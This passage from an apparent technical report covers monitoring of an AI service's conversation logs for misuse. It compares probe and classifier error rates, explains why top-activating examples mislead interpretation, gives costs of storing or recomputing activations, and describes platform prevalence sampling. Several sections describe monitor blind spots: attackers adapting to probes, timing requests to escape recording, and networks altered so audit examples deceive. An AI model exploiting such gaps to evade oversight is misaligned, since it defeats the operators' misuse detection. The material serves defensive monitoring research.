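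On 24 classification tasks with the open model Gemma-2-9B, the rules averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a probe using all 16,000 features of an autoencoder. The rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates, and took 99.98% less memory than that probe. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than either. The comparison favours the rules somewhat, because they could use every layer and token while the larger probe used only the last token at one layer. Under the same restriction, rules of up to five gates were 7.6 points less accurate than the larger probe.

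The short rules can expose a bad dataset, because a person can see when a rule depends on something irrelevant. They are less suited to choosing which conversations to retain. A yes-or-no rule can't rank conversations, so if it flags more than the store can hold, the operator needs another score to choose among them. An accuracy near 80% is also far too low for rare misuse. If the rules were wrong equally often on positive and negative examples, one with average accuracy would flag almost two million harmless conversations out of ten million. A rule that checks whether a feature appears anywhere is also more likely to flag long conversations by chance, as is any score based on a maximum.

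A more promising use is to run many such rules on conversations that another probe has already selected. The rules could sort the stored conversations by topic and show reviewers which features triggered each rule.

### What the test sets leave out

These test sets, like most published ones, contain a far higher share of misuse than a real log does. Attacks made up over a third of the Gemini test examples and about 39% of the biology test that used WildChat. This affects choices that depend on the mix, such as where to set a cascade's thresholds, but doesn't by itself bias recall or the false positive rate.

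The misuse is also often artificial. In the Gemini study, experts wrote or selected the short attacks, and the researchers generated the multi-turn attacks and assembled the long ones. The testers in the Anthropic study were real people, but they worked on a set list of questions for a reward. Someone planning an actual attack may ask for help in smaller pieces and already know some of the answers. All these methods remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to a particular probe.

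The month of live traffic consists of real requests, but those the system did not flag are unlabeled, so its recall on live misuse is unknown.

### How many cases reach the kept set

The following table applies published error rates to the hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day and 100 cases of misuse. The operator keeps every conversation the classifier flags, and its reviewers read a random 1,000 of them. The last three columns are the author's calculations, which assume the test error rates carry over to the log. The Gemini rows use the results for short prompts.

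| Classifier | False positive rate | Recall | Conversations kept | Cases kept | Cases found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, attention probe | 1% | 43% | 100,000 | 43 | 0.4 |
| McKenzie and colleagues, best language model | 1% | 55% | 100,000 | 55 | 0.5 |
| Kramár and colleagues, linear probe | 1.05% | 86% | 105,000 | 86 | 0.8 |
| Kramár and colleagues, rolling attention | 0.7% | 91% | 70,000 | 91 | 1.3 |
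| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 91% | 30,000 | 91 | 3.0 |
| Kramár and colleagues, AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 90% | 10,000 | 90 | 8.9 |

The two studies tested for different things, so the rows show what each set of error rates would mean and don't rank the methods. With a retention budget of 100,000 conversations, a probe could discard about 99% of the log and still keep 43 to 91 of the 100 cases. That would save a lot of storage, but reviewers reading the retained conversations at random would find few of the cases.

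If the retention budget were also 1,000, the operator would need to know recall at a false positive rate of about 0.01%, which none of these studies reports.

Long conversations could use up the larger budget too. If 1% of the log were harmless prompts of the same length as those in the Gemini tests, the 20-head maximum probe would keep about 82,000 of them, while rolling attention would keep about 1,200.

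A second classifier helps reviewers only if it can remove the probe's false alarms. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash checks everything that the rolling attention probe flagged, and again misses 8.6% of the attacks. About 84 attacks would remain for review. If Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless conversations, its rate for ordinary prompts, only about 210 of those would remain, and reviewers could read everything and find all 84 attacks.

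But the conversations that a probe wrongly flags are unlikely to be ordinary. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless cybersecurity questions that experts had chosen for their resemblance to attacks. At that rate, nearly 10,000 false alarms would remain, and reviewing 1,000 flags at random would turn up about eight cases. An operator could find out which estimate is closer by labelling a few hundred of the probe's flags from its own traffic. Nearly all would be harmless, so the operator could use them to measure how many false alarms the second classifier clears.

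## Experiments on what the highest-activating examples show and hide

To learn what a single unit inside a neural network responds to, interpretability researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. This is top-k retention with activation in place of the risk score. Several experiments have tested what those inputs leave out. The results matter to any operator that keeps its strongest activations and uses them to infer what a unit detects.

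### Naming a unit from its top examples

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large collection of text or images through the model and record how strongly the unit activates on each item.
2. Keep the ten or twenty items with the highest activation.
3. Ask a person or a language model what these items have in common, and use the answer as an explanation of the unit.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this a popular approach and adds a fourth step, in which a language model uses the explanation to predict which other texts activate the unit.

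The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one entry in an activation vector. Neurons are often hard to explain because they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Sparse autoencoders, which the previous section introduced as a basis for readable probes, are meant to separate such mixtures. The autoencoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each of its features from the activation vector $x$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from those strengths:

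$$f_i = \max(0,\ e_i^\top x + b_i), \qquad x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ to make the rebuilt vector accurate while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Since only a few features can contribute to any one token, each tends to specialise in something that recurs in the data. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 features and trained on one layer. On average, 30 to 66 features were active for a token, depending on the layer.

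Training doesn't label features, so someone has to work out what each one means. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which builds autoencoders for rare concepts, has a language model explain each feature from its ten highest-activating examples.

### The interpretability illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about this procedure. The researchers used BERT to turn about 625,000 sentences into vectors of 768 numbers each. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

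The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three sources. In Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one of these sources would have given the neuron a confident and wrong explanation.

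To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Two people read each set, knowing which source it came from but not whether the sentences were a unit's top examples or a random selection. The researchers also included random directions, ranking sentences by a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers instead of by a single neuron.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both readers found a pattern |
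|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a shared theme among the top examples is poor evidence that the model uses a direction to represent that theme. The same caution applies to a misuse probe, because even one with random weights might well produce a top-ten list with a clear theme.

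Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. That average probably comes from at most 12 neurons, because each neuron needs sets from two or more sources and there were only 25 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each source occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the furthest sentences in any direction differ from source to source. Second, sentences on the same topic lie close together within a region, so the furthest ten often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and one reader found 0.56 patterns per set while another found 1.6.

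Unusual sentences also filled much of the top-ten lists. On the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the 7,680 places across all 768 neurons, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 lists. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, but if an operator keeps a top-k list for every feature, a few strange conversations will probably fill many of the places.

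Some directions did have a stable meaning, which was visible across the whole range of activation. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest band to the highest. Within a single source, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance alone would almost never produce that.

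The study covers one small model and whole-sentence vectors, and it predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. The illusion may be weaker for sparse autoencoder features, since each is meant to have one meaning.

### Several meanings and altered networks

A unit can also respond to many kinds of thing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) warn in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that the usual nine highest-activating images may show only one of them. They cite a face-detecting unit in an image classifier that responded to both human and lion faces.

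A modest difference in activation strength can completely hide one of the things a unit responds to. Suppose a unit's activation averages 10 on human faces and 8 on lion faces, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the collection has 10,000 images of each. The top nine images would all have activations of around 13 or more. The chance that they include even one lion is well under 1%, although the unit clearly responds to lions.

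Someone who can change the model can also deliberately make its examples misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Don't trust your eyes* for synthetic images, which researchers generate to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. A unit with this circuit could respond to feathers in photographs while its synthetic image showed a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

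That circuit wouldn't affect a list of real examples, but Geirhos and colleagues cite other work in which researchers altered networks so that the top-k natural images were misleading too. Such lists are easy to manipulate because an attacker can replace the top ten of ten million inputs by changing the unit's response to only about ten of them, which ordinary tests of the model would be unlikely to detect. The risk is small for an operator that trains its own model, but larger for an outside auditor who sees only the top examples or a company that runs a model it got from someone else.

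### How researchers score an explanation

In a common test, people look at a neuron's top examples and judge whether an explanation of the neuron fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this measures only recall, here the share of strongly activating inputs that match the explanation. If a neuron's top images are all golden retrievers, the explanation "animal" gets a perfect score, even if the neuron doesn't activate on any other animal.

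Paulo and colleagues instead treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Three of their scores matter here:

- For detection, a language model reads the explanation and several texts, and decides which texts activate the feature.
- For fuzzing, it sees texts with some words marked, and decides whether the feature is active on the marked words.
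- For embedding, a small model turns the explanation and the texts into vectors. The score is the AUROC when texts are ranked by how close they are to the explanation.

Guessing scores about 0.5 on all three. An older method, simulation, uses a language model to predict the feature's strength on every token, then correlates the predictions with the real values. It costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing, and researchers usually ran it on only a few examples, including the strongest ones.

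People's ratings of 81 explanations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection and 0.32 with embedding.

### Top examples against the whole range

One remedy is to write explanations from examples of every activation strength. Paulo and colleagues credit this idea to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study of sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. Paulo and colleagues tested it on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation from 40 short texts. The researchers scored the explanation on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that didn't. The table gives median scores.

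| Examples used to write the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers from each activation band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling across the range raised fuzzing scores by four points and detection scores by two. The top examples scored best on embedding, the measure that agreed least with human judgments. These differences are small compared with the variation between features, since the middle half of the fuzzing scores for the banded method ran from 0.69 to 0.87.

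The medians also hide opposite effects on individual features. One feature seemed, from its top examples, to represent a buffer, something that separates or protects. It also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. An explanation based on examples from the whole range included these and scored 0.95 on fuzzing, compared with 0.80 for the one based on top examples. Another feature responded to descriptions of food. The explanation based on its top examples identified this and scored 0.89. The language model's explanation from random examples was a vague statement about prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.57.

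Explanations from top examples were generally more accurate on texts that didn't activate the feature, but less accurate on texts that activated it weakly. A test that used only strong activations would have missed this weakness. For example, *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes its positive test examples from above the median activation, so its test can't show how well an explanation works below the median.

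Random and banded sampling gave similar results because each tenth of the activation distribution contains the same number of texts, so taking four from each is close to taking 40 at random. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit from a uniform reservoir of the records that activate a feature, without working out the bands in advance.

Several later papers sample across the activation range but don't repeat the comparison. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) writes explanations from four examples in each of ten activation bands. It also reports accuracy by band, which showed that explanations stayed more accurate at weak activations for transcoders, a related kind of network, than for sparse autoencoders.

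Others drop the explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives a language model four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asks it to pick the one that doesn't. The four activating texts come from the same randomly chosen tenth of the range. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs this test six times in every tenth that has enough examples. It counts a feature as interpretable if at least half the answers are right, compared with 20% for guessing.

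*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests explanations more strictly. A language model has to use the explanation of a feature to predict which activation band each document came from, including a band for documents where the feature is inactive.

### Human raters and the full range of images

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) tested explanations of neurons in two image classifiers by correlating, across all images, each neuron's activation with whether the explanation fitted the image. Having people label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation, and a small uniform sample would usually contain no example of a rare concept.

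They solved this with the weighted sampling described earlier. An image's chance of selection rose with the product of its activation and a low-compute model's estimate of whether the concept was present, both measured relative to their averages. A small constant kept every image's chance above zero. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth as many labels. Sampling by the square of the activation alone, which needs no second model, also clearly outperformed uniform sampling.

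The researchers then compared five explanation methods on 200 neurons. The best, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, while two methods that use language models to describe the top images had 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did better partly because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations.

The comparison doesn't cleanly test that idea because the methods differ in other ways. The winning method also got its labels from SigLIP, the same low-compute model that guided the sampling and, in half of the results, helped interpret the raters' answers. When SigLIP wasn't used to interpret the answers, the winning method led the better of the two language-model methods by only 0.178 to 0.158 on one classifier.

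### What a store of top activations would miss

The top examples from a deployment log would be far more extreme than those in these experiments. Paulo and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens, in which about 30% of the features in a typical layer activated no more than 200 times. For a feature that activated 200 times, the top 40 examples are a fifth of its activations. If the hypothetical service's ten million daily conversations average 1,000 tokens, one day's log has a thousand times as many tokens as that sample. The same feature would activate about 200,000 times a day, and the top 40 examples would be 0.02% of its activations.

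Suppose one feature responds to explosives and is active in 50,000 of the day's conversations. The 1,000 strongest activations come from mining manuals and war novels, which mention explosives in every paragraph. Another 20,000 conversations activate it moderately. Most of these are chemistry homework, but 40 come from people who are planning an attack and choose their words carefully. An operator who stored only the top 1,000 would keep none of those 40, and might reasonably label the feature "mining and military fiction" and stop looking at it.

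A uniform sample of 1,000 from the 50,000 conversations would include about 400 of the moderate ones, enough to show that the feature also responds to chemistry questions. But the sample would contain only 0.8 cases of misuse on average, and reviewers would have to read about 1,500 of the moderate conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling across the range can therefore correct the explanation of the feature with far fewer conversations than it needs to find misuse.

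The log also covers only one population of inputs. Wilam (2026) argues in *Calibrated concept profiles* that any reading of a neuron is a distribution over a chosen set of inputs, and that researchers should state the set. The same feature could have different top examples in a coding assistant's log than in a general chatbot's, just as neuron 221 did on Quora and Wikipedia. An operator that explains its features using one product's log should check the explanations before using them on another product.

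A feature may not respond to every text that fits its explanation, even when the explanation is correct. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature responded. Many features that were easy to interpret often failed to respond. People who compared the missed texts with the original examples confirmed that they were similar. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider, across seven variants. Keeping records according to how strongly they activate a feature would miss such texts at any threshold above zero, and so would randomly sampling the records that activate it.

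### The case for top examples

Top examples are easy to collect and quick to read, and an operator that uses top-k retention already has them. They are often the clearest evidence of what a feature is about, as with the food feature. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise the focus on top examples for neurons, but think it may suit sparse autoencoder features better, because these are more likely to have one meaning.

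The argument is stronger for rare features, and most features are active in less than 0.1% of texts, whereas the scoring sets contain equal numbers of active and inactive texts. Suppose one explanation matches 80% of active texts and 30% of inactive ones, while a narrower explanation matches 60% and 10%. Both classify 75% of texts correctly on a balanced set. If the feature is active in 0.1% of texts, about 0.27% of the broad explanation's matches are active, compared with 0.6% of the narrow one's. The narrow explanation is more useful for searching a log. The broad one is safer for deciding that a feature is unrelated to misuse, because that decision depends on knowing everything the feature responds to.

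Some methods keep the top examples and try to correct for their faults. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so that a neuron with two meanings can get two explanations. It then generates new images from each explanation and checks whether they activate the neuron. This check catches wrong explanations, but the method can't find a meaning that never appears among the top images.

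*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches by writing each explanation from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. It also tests some explanations on texts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. These texts are harder to reject than random ones.

An operator could keep a similar mixture for its own features. Keeping thirty 33-token passages for each of 131,000 features would mean storing about 130 million tokens, or roughly half a gigabyte of text.

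## The measured cost of recording activations while a model serves users

A server normally overwrites activations moments after computing them. To apply a new probe to last month's traffic, an operator must have saved the activations or be able to recompute them.

### Activations against text

In a hypothetical model whose activation vectors each contain 8,192 two-byte numbers, storing the activations for one token takes about 16 KB per layer. If conversations average 2,000 tokens, one layer takes about 33 MB per conversation, or 328 TB a day for ten million conversations a day. Storing all the layers of an 80-layer model would take about 26,000 TB a day.

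The text takes about four bytes a token, or 8 KB per conversation and 80 GB a day. A year of text would fit in less than a tenth of the space needed for one day of single-layer activations.

Published figures are of the same order. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates that 1,500 tokens take 1.97 GB at this width and depth, and three times as much if the operator also saves the outputs of the two main parts of each layer. The interpretability company Goodfire recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open trillion-parameter model, over three billion tokens, which took about 33 TB after compression (*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*). The hypothetical service handles that many tokens in under four hours.

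### What to store instead

The table compares the options for one layer.

| What the operator stores | Per conversation | Ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One risk score | 4 bytes | 40 MB |
| A score for every token | 4 KB | 40 GB |
| Text | 8 KB | 80 GB |
| Average activation vector | 16 KB | 164 GB |
| Activations at the ten highest-scoring tokens | 164 KB | 1.6 TB |
| Sparse features | 1 MB | 10 TB |
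| Compressed activations | 9 MB | 91 TB |
| Full activations | 33 MB | 328 TB |

An operator that stores only the final scores can move the threshold or refit the calibration curve, but it can't apply a new probe. If it also stores the score for each token, it can switch from an average to a maximum or a rolling window, as long as the probe's weights stay the same.

The average vector is more useful than its size suggests, because

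$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j = w^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\right)$$

Any future linear probe with mean pooling will therefore score an old conversation exactly as it would have at the time. Probes that use attention, a maximum or a window won't work, and a short attack in a long conversation will barely affect the average.

Storing activations for only the highest-scoring tokens in a conversation preserves short attacks if the current probe scores them highly, but it can lose the others, just as top-k retention of whole records can. If a new probe scores a conversation by its highest token score, the stored tokens give a lower bound on that score. Adding a few random tokens would at least provide a sample of the model's activations from the rest of the conversation.

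The sparse-feature row uses a measurement from *Circuit Insights* (2025), where the features for 24 million tokens took about 12 GB per layer, or about 500 bytes per token per layer. These features come from a particular trained network, so anything that network failed to capture can't be recovered from them.

The table's figure for compressed activations is the best result in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a size reduction of up to 3.6 times. The method rounds each number to eight bits and then applies an ordinary compression program. A new probe can still be run on the rounded values, but the operator should check whether rounding moves any scores across the probe's threshold. Activations saved from one layer can't be used with a later probe that needs a different layer.

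### Recomputing activations from text

In a standard language model, later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones, so one pass over the finished conversation recovers the activations the model computed while writing it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses this method. The researchers generate and save the text, then run the prompt and answer through the model together and collect activations at chosen positions.

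To recompute activations later, the operator needs the same model version and the full context, including hidden instructions, tool results, images and any reasoning the user didn't see. If the record starts halfway through a conversation, the recomputed activations will be wrong. Saving the token IDs is safer than saving only the text, since a later version of the software might split the text differently. Even then, small rounding differences can remain. Keeping the weights is easy by comparison, because a trillion-parameter model takes 2 TB at two bytes per parameter.

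Recomputation is also faster than the original conversation because a model reads existing text many tokens at a time (prefill) but writes new text one token at a time (decoding). Goodfire needed only prefill and reached 14,000 tokens a second on eight graphics processors (GPUs). At that speed, recomputing one layer for 10,000 kept conversations would take about 24 minutes. Recomputing the hypothetical service's entire day of conversations would take about 17 eight-GPU machines a full day.

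Whether storing activations costs less than recomputing them depends on how much of the data is reused. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a Google project that trained autoencoders on every layer of two models, found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Its training runs reused all the data. At those costs, an operator that revisits fewer than about one in ten records might spend less by recomputing. Reviewers of the hypothetical log read one conversation in ten thousand, which strongly favours saving text for most records and recomputing activations for the few that matter.

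An operator that wants to train an autoencoder on its own traffic doesn't need the full log either. In one configuration in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), reusing a 153 GiB buffer 64 times replaced 9.54 TiB of fresh activations with little loss of quality. The buffer held about 20 million vectors, about as many as there are tokens in 10,000 of the hypothetical conversations.

### Where the delay comes from

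To save activations during serving, the operator has to move them from the GPU to the computer's main memory. *PlaneZip* (2026), a hardware proposal for compressing such transfers, assumes the connection carries 64 GB a second in each direction. At that rate, the connection could carry the activations from all 80 layers of the hypothetical model for about 49,000 tokens a second.

Simple recording code causes delays even well below that limit. It may make the GPU wait for each copy to finish. It may also break up the CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the server replays as a unit, so that the main processor has to launch operations one by one. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that saving activations during generation slowed it substantially, and that collecting about 3 TB of data took weeks to months.

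Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, avoid both problems with a system called DMI-Lib:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved part of its own memory and carries on with the model's work.
2. It posts a short note giving the location and size of the copy.
3. A separate program on the main processor collects the copies in batches.
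4. Other programs match the data to the right conversations and write it to a database.

Goodfire uses a similar design and reports difficulty with the fourth step. Servers mix tokens from many users in one batch and split long prompts into pieces, so the writing program has to reassemble each conversation. A mistake could attach one user's activations to another user's record.

Yu and colleagues measured the two causes of delay on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

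| Method | Added time, prefill | Added time, decoding |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib without the reserved GPU buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Built-in export in the Hugging Face library | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| Standard PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

The built-in export barely slows the model's computation, but it has to wait for the copies to finish. Without its buffer, DMI-Lib can no longer use the recorded graph, and nearly all of the added time comes from slower computation. PyTorch hooks, the usual research tool, slow the computation and also wait for the copies.

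### DMI-Lib under load

The main tests of DMI-Lib used three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 GPU. For 500 saved requests run in batches, DMI-Lib added 1.0% to 3.3% to the running time when it recorded one vector per layer plus two final outputs. The best alternative added 20% to 42.5%. With seven recording points per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks.

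Live serving is a harder test because users notice each delay. Yu and colleagues sent requests at random times to vLLM, a widely used serving program, and saved activations from every layer. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token at rates up to 16 requests a second. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. A debugging tool for Nvidia's serving program took roughly twice as long per token as plain vLLM at low request rates. With vLLM Hook, a plug-in for reading and changing a model's internal states (*vLLM Hook v1*, 2026), the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive, even at one request a second.

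These tests kept the database in memory. In a separate test, writing to disk added 4.9% to the running time, so an operator that stores everything should expect somewhat higher overhead than the headline figures.

The design can't prevent a slowdown when activations arrive faster than the connection can carry them. In a prefill-only test, recording from all 325 available points added 575% to 726% to the running time, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. The recorded points included attention patterns, which hold a number for every pair of tokens. For a 2,000-token conversation and a layer with 64 attention heads, these patterns would take about 512 MB, nearly 16 times as much as the hypothetical model's activations.

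DMI-Lib can instead drop some requests from the recording, which cut the added time in one overloaded test from 692% to 56%. But the choice of which requests to drop can bias the log. One setting drops the newest requests first, so a conversation's chance of being recorded depends on how busy the server is when it arrives. Nobody knows that chance in advance, and an attacker who sends requests at peak times may be recorded less often. Another setting gives priority to chosen request numbers. An operator could draw those numbers at random beforehand and keep the sample small enough to record even at peak load, and would then know each request's chance of being recorded.

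### ORIGAMI and scoring on the GPU

*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) keeps the activations on the GPU, runs probes and similar programs inside the recorded graph, and sends out only the results. A probe score or a list of active features is usually a few bytes per request, so the connection out of the GPU is no longer a constraint.

The tests ran nine programs on four open models with 8 to 123 billion parameters, using two Nvidia A100 GPUs, or eight for the largest model. Each test sent 250 prompts to a fully loaded vLLM server. Throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. A probe that read one layer was among the programs that reduced throughput least, while those that changed every layer reduced it most. With six programs running at once, throughput was 9.7% below that of plain vLLM.

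Sparse autoencoders add much more overhead. One autoencoder increased the average time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and five increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. They also occupy GPU memory that the server needs to track conversations in progress. On a 70-billion-parameter model, five autoencoders took 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Switching them off and reclaiming the memory raised the number of conversations the server could handle at once from about 35 to 50. An operator could run autoencoders only during an investigation, or apply them later to recomputed activations.

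ORIGAMI suits an operator that already knows which score it wants, while DMI-Lib suits one that wants to choose later. Combining them seems practical. The operator would score every conversation on the GPU, hold its activations briefly in main memory, and write them to disk only if the final score is high enough. At ten million conversations a day lasting a minute each, about 7,000 would be in progress at any time, and holding one layer's activations for all of them would take about 230 GB across all the servers.

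### Reading the percentages

Each study measures slowdown against its own baseline, so a system with a small percentage slowdown can still be slow. DMI-Lib's batch tests compare it with the Hugging Face library. In the tests reported for *vLLM-Lens*, another recording plug-in, saving one layer's activations made vLLM about 20% slower, but it was still eight times as fast as saving the same activations with Hugging Face. An operator should therefore compare tokens per second on its own hardware.

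Desai and colleagues report about 20 tokens a second while recording every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, but this speed needs checking because the caption of their summary table still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured ones.

The test loads were also much lighter than those of a large public service. DMI-Lib's live tests lasted 30 seconds at each request rate, and the average prompt in its datasets was under 250 tokens. ORIGAMI's main tests used 512-token prompts and 128-token answers. Neither study tested whether the recorded data helped find misuse. To test this, researchers would need a log with known cases of misuse, and would have to check whether a probe run later on the stored activations found cases the original score had missed.

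### Long conversations

The Gemini study described earlier shows that stored activations can still be difficult to use. At the hypothetical model's width, a single layer's activations for one of the study's 900,000-token prompts would take up about 15 GB, as much as those for 450 ordinary conversations.

Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit their long test set on one machine with Google's AI chips, so they spread it across many ordinary processors, each of which loaded a random part. For training, they had to load the data in portions and alternate between datasets to keep the mix steady. A purpose-built loading system improved their use of the chips about fivefold.

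Kramár and colleagues still recommend storing activations on disk for probes that read a single layer, because it makes trying out new designs much faster. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends recomputing activations during training instead. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to that paper's use of several layers, which multiplies both the storage space and the loading time.

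Scoring a long prompt doesn't require storing its activations. An attention probe, for instance, can keep running sums for the numerator and denominator of its formula. But recomputing the activations for a suspicious passage near the end of a 900,000-token prompt means processing everything before it again. For prompts this long, it may be worth saving the activations for a thousand tokens around the highest-scoring passage, which would take only about 16 MB.

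## How content platforms measure rare violations in their logs

Social platforms run the best-documented production systems for sampling by risk score. Meta and YouTube publish regular estimates of how often users see content that breaks their rules, and Pinterest has described its system in enough detail for others to copy the method. Transparency laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act increasingly push platforms towards such measurements.

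All three count views instead of items. Facebook compares prevalence to an air-quality reading, which gives the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, the prevalence is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

A post with a million views counts as much as a million posts with one view each, and a single label covers all million views. A conversation with an AI model normally has one user, so every $C_j$ is 1 and each label covers only one conversation.

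Meta leaves private conversations on Messenger and Instagram out of its measurement. They are the part of its service most like an AI log, because AI conversations are also private.

Written rules make the platforms' labelling easier too. A reviewer can check a photo against a nudity policy, but Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it can't give prevalence figures for misinformation in the same way. Much AI misuse is closer to misinformation in this respect, because a farmer and a poisoner can ask the same question about pesticides, and a reviewer may not be able to tell from the text which of them asked it.

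### A day's sample at Pinterest

Dobi and colleagues give each item that users viewed that day the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models, the exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and scores count, and $\epsilon$ is a small floor. In production both exponents are 1, so the weight is views times score, plus a little for the floor. The floor gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of selection. An item that has no score yet gets a stand-in, such as the day's median.

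The system then draws a fixed number of items with the weighted reservoir described earlier. A multimodal language model labels each item. Each label takes about 3,000 tokens for the instructions and 400 for the image, so labeling 100,000 items a day takes about 340 million tokens. Pinterest estimates that this costs about 95% less than using human reviewers.

The last step undoes the unequal sampling. If $p_j$ is an item's share of the total weight, the estimate over the sampled items is

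$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

When both exponents are 1, the views cancel and each sampled item has a weight of $1/(s_i+\epsilon)$. Suppose a sample has 500 items that scored 0.5, of which 50 break the rule, and 500 that scored 0.01, of which one does. Each item in the first group has a weight of 2, and each item in the second has a weight of 100. The weights of the violations add up to 200, half of which comes from the one low-scoring violation. The whole sample has a weight of 51,000, so the estimated prevalence is 0.39%, although 5.1% of the sampled items are violations.

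Pinterest also stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of the content, so it can use the same labels to estimate prevalence for each group without drawing a new sample. An AI operator could do the same by product or language, though each group would contain only a few cases of misuse.

Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement and takes no action against content or users because of them. An AI operator would find that separation hard to maintain, because it could hardly ignore a sampled record that showed someone planning an attack.

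### More violations for the same budget

Dobi and colleagues compared this method with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs, using the same number of labels for both. Sampling public posts by views alone corresponds to sampling conversations uniformly, so the comparison also applies to an AI log. The table also lists typical daily budgets and the smallest change between two weeks that Pinterest could detect 80% of the time.

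| Policy area | Labels a day | Violations in the sample, against views-only sampling | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times as many | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times as many | 6.5% |
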